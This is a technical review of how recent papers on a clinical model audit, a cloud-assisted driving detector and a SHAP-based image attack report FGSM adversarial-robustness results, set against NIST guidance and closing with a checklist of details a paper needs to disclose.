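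The FGSM test measures the change in AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The component score is 1 minus the fall in AUROC on 100 test patients. Epsilon was 0.15 for the breast cancer data, which the paper describes as raw features, and 0.05 for the intensive care data, which were standardized. These are the reference results:

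| Data and model | Defense | FGSM score | Total score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, logistic regression | None | 0.004 | 56.84 | Not recommended |
| Breast cancer, random forest | Adjusted probabilities | 0.521 | 71.21 | Conditional |
| Breast cancer, XGBoost | Training on FGSM examples | 1.000 | 90.41 | Production |
| Intensive care, logistic regression | None | 0.767 | 55.60 | Not recommended |
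| Intensive care, random forest | Adjusted probabilities | 0.324 | 59.60 | Not recommended |
| Intensive care, XGBoost | Training on FGSM examples | 1.000 | 77.71 | Conditional |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 matched the reference values within the allowed tolerance in all 18 of their runs, and GPT-4o did so in 11 of 18. These results support the main conclusion that some agents can follow a detailed audit specification, but they do not show whether the specification measures robustness well.

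Eniolade also concludes that the perfect FGSM scores confirm the defense works against the attack used in the audit, but the evidence is weak. Tree-based models have no useful gradients, so Eniolade took the gradients from a logistic regression fitted to 30 percent of the training data. Eniolade acknowledges that the perturbations may have been little more than noise to XGBoost, and that the audit cannot distinguish this from real resistance. Eniolade also tested no XGBoost model without the defense, so the effect of the defense cannot be separated from the effect of the model type. The undefended XGBoost models that Rajhans and Khawarev tested withstood one weak attack on most datasets but failed under Square Attack.

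The verdict depends on this uncertain score. If a stronger attack lowered the breast cancer XGBoost model's FGSM score below about 0.70, its total would fall below 80, changing its verdict from "production" to "conditional". The boundary test offers little protection against an inflated FGSM score. It moves from one patient toward the nearest patient of the other class in at most 100 steps of 0.05, a total distance of 5. On the breast cancer data, nearly every search ran out of steps before reaching the boundary, even for the logistic regression that FGSM defeated completely.

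The paper describes the score for a fall from perfect to chance performance as near 0, but the formula gives 0.5. The breast cancer random forest scored 0.521, so it was ranking patients at about chance level under attack, yet it still received a "conditional" verdict.

Epsilon is hard to interpret here as well. In the original units of the breast cancer data, the standard deviation is about 350 for average cell area and about 0.014 for average smoothness, so a change of 0.15 is negligible for area but more than ten standard deviations for smoothness. One of the eight features in the intensive care data is the patient's sex, which FGSM shifts by a fraction, producing a value that no real record could contain.

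### Object detection for cloud-assisted driving

Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) report results for both FGSM and PGD in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*. Their small robot car sends camera images to a server, where the detector YOLOv8n looks for vehicles, signs and traffic lights. They trained the detector on images from a set of 2,414 frames and attacked it with full access to its parameters. PGD took 10 steps of size 0.01. The table gives the results at the largest epsilon, 0.04. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds.

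| Attack | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| FGSM | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| PGD | 0.22 | 0.15 |

FGSM cut recall by about a third, and PGD cut it by 78 percent. A reader who saw only the FGSM result would think the detector still finds nearly half of the objects. The results support the conclusion that small perturbations can make this detector unreliable. Doubts about masked gradients don't weaken that conclusion, because the attacks succeeded.

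Al Islam and El-Wakeel equate epsilons of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 with 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. But on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.04 is about 10/255, and 8/255 is about 0.031. It is unclear which size they used, so nobody can compare their results exactly with those of another detector at 8/255.

They also conclude that adversarial images and network problems together make the car's control less stable, but the driving experiments do not test this. In those experiments, they delayed or dropped network data and recorded the car's path and its stops at signs. The paper reports no drive under FGSM or PGD, either alone or combined with network problems. Lower recall does not necessarily mean unsafe driving, because a missed stop sign in one frame may not matter if the detector finds it in the next.

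### FGSM as the baseline for a SHAP attack

In January 2026, Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, turned an explanation method into an attack. They compute a SHAP score for every pixel and select those with strong scores and values near 0 or 1. The attack moves each selected pixel toward the middle of the range, by an amount proportional to its score. (The text also calls for pushing pixels that count against the class toward the extremes, but the published formula does not do this.)

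The comparison covers four datasets. The networks for animal and human faces are small, with about 76,000 parameters each. The network for cats and dogs is EfficientNetB7, which has more than 66 million.

| Dataset | Misclassified under FGSM | FGSM epsilon | Misclassified under SHAP attack | SHAP attack strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 52% | 0.2 | 73% | 50 |
| Cats and dogs | 98% | 0.01 | 89% | 80 |
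| MNIST | 34% | 0.2 | 60% | 1.5 |
| Human faces | 69% | 0.2 | 98% | 60 |

Mollard and colleagues conclude that SHAP attacks cause misclassification more reliably than FGSM, especially when gradients are masked. The SHAP attack did cause more misclassification on three of the four datasets, but the two attacks had no common limit on perturbation size. The researchers adjusted each attack's strength by eye until the changes seemed hard to notice or, on MNIST, about equally noticeable. At their suggested starting strength, the SHAP attack changes a pixel by 0.1 if its score is two standard deviations from zero, and by 0.3 if its score is six standard deviations from zero. FGSM at 0.2 changes every pixel by 0.2. The perturbations differ in both max norm and Euclidean length, so the table cannot show which attack causes more misclassification at a given perturbation size.

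An epsilon of 0.2 is also very large for a color photograph, since it changes each value by 51 of 255 levels. FGSM may have overshot nearby adversarial examples at that distance, and a smaller epsilon might have caused more errors. The pathology study with six attacks judged visibility in a more repeatable way, though it used only three images and one doctor. The doctor labeled images attacked at 50 strengths without knowing the strengths, and the researchers fitted a curve to find the detection threshold.

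The gradient masking explanation was not tested. FGSM sometimes made a network more confident in the correct class, which either masking or curvature of the loss could cause. Using PGD, a smaller epsilon and a gradient-free attack would have helped to separate these causes. PGD would also have been a fairer baseline than FGSM, because SHAP scores take far more computation than the single gradient FGSM uses.

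The baseline may have taken more than one step. Mollard and colleagues attribute their version of FGSM to *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, but elsewhere in their own paper they describe that work as the source of the iterative version.

### Official guidance

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2025, mentions FGSM as an efficient one-step attack but neither recommends it nor warns against it. The taxonomy also sets no standard epsilon or required list of attacks for image classifiers.

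Its general advice on evaluation nevertheless rules out relying on FGSM to validate a defense. Citing the field's history of broken defenses, Vassilev and colleagues call for strong adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense, and want people who propose a defense to try to break it themselves. By this standard, the clinical audit's hardened models have not had the most important test, a strong adaptive attack. Vassilev and colleagues also state that using stronger attacks in adversarial training produces more resilient models.

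NIST also warns that results from different papers are "routinely incomparable" because their assumptions and methods differ. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) describes the same problem for defenses in medical imaging.

Two further points in the taxonomy limit what an FGSM result can show about real attackers. Attacks designed for images often produce impossible inputs when applied to network traffic or other data with fixed rules, as with the fractional change to a patient's sex. Real attackers may also use simpler methods. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images instead of using optimization. White-box tests are still useful for estimating the worst case, but they don't measure how often such attacks occur.

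### What a paper needs to disclose

A reader needs the following details to interpret an FGSM figure:

- Input scale and epsilon: the range of the inputs when the program adds epsilon, and whether this happens before or after standardization. For data with mixed units, the paper should give the change to each feature in its own units.
- Clipping: without it, FGSM can make a black pixel darker than black, so the network may look less robust than it is to real images.
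- Label: whether the gradient uses the correct label or the network's prediction. If the network already misclassifies an image, raising the loss for its wrong prediction can push it back to the correct class.
- Training: whether the network trained on FGSM or similar examples, since such a network can learn to resist the single step alone.
- Source of the gradient: the tested model or a substitute.
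- Number of steps: one, or several under a name such as "iterative FGSM".

The three recent papers leave different gaps:

| Detail | Clinical audit | Driving | SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input scale | Raw or standardized, depending on the dataset | Two conflicting versions of epsilon | 0 to 1 |
| Clipping under FGSM | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Label | Not stated | Annotated objects | Target class |
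| Training on FGSM examples | Yes, for XGBoost | None described | None described |
| Source of the gradient | Substitute model | Tested detector | Tested network |
| Number of steps | One | One | Unclear |

The missing label matters even for logistic regression, the audit's simplest model. If the program followed the gradient of the model's score without using a label, every patient's score would move by the same amount, so the patients' ranking and the AUROC would not change. Readers have to infer from the published fall in AUROC that the reference program used labels.

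A full description of an FGSM evaluation takes only a few lines. For example, a paper might state that the attack was one FGSM step with an epsilon of 8/255 on pixels between 0 and 1, with the result clipped to that range, and that it used the correct labels and the tested network's own gradients. It might also state that the network had no adversarial training and that its accuracy on 10,000 test images fell from 94 to 31 percent.
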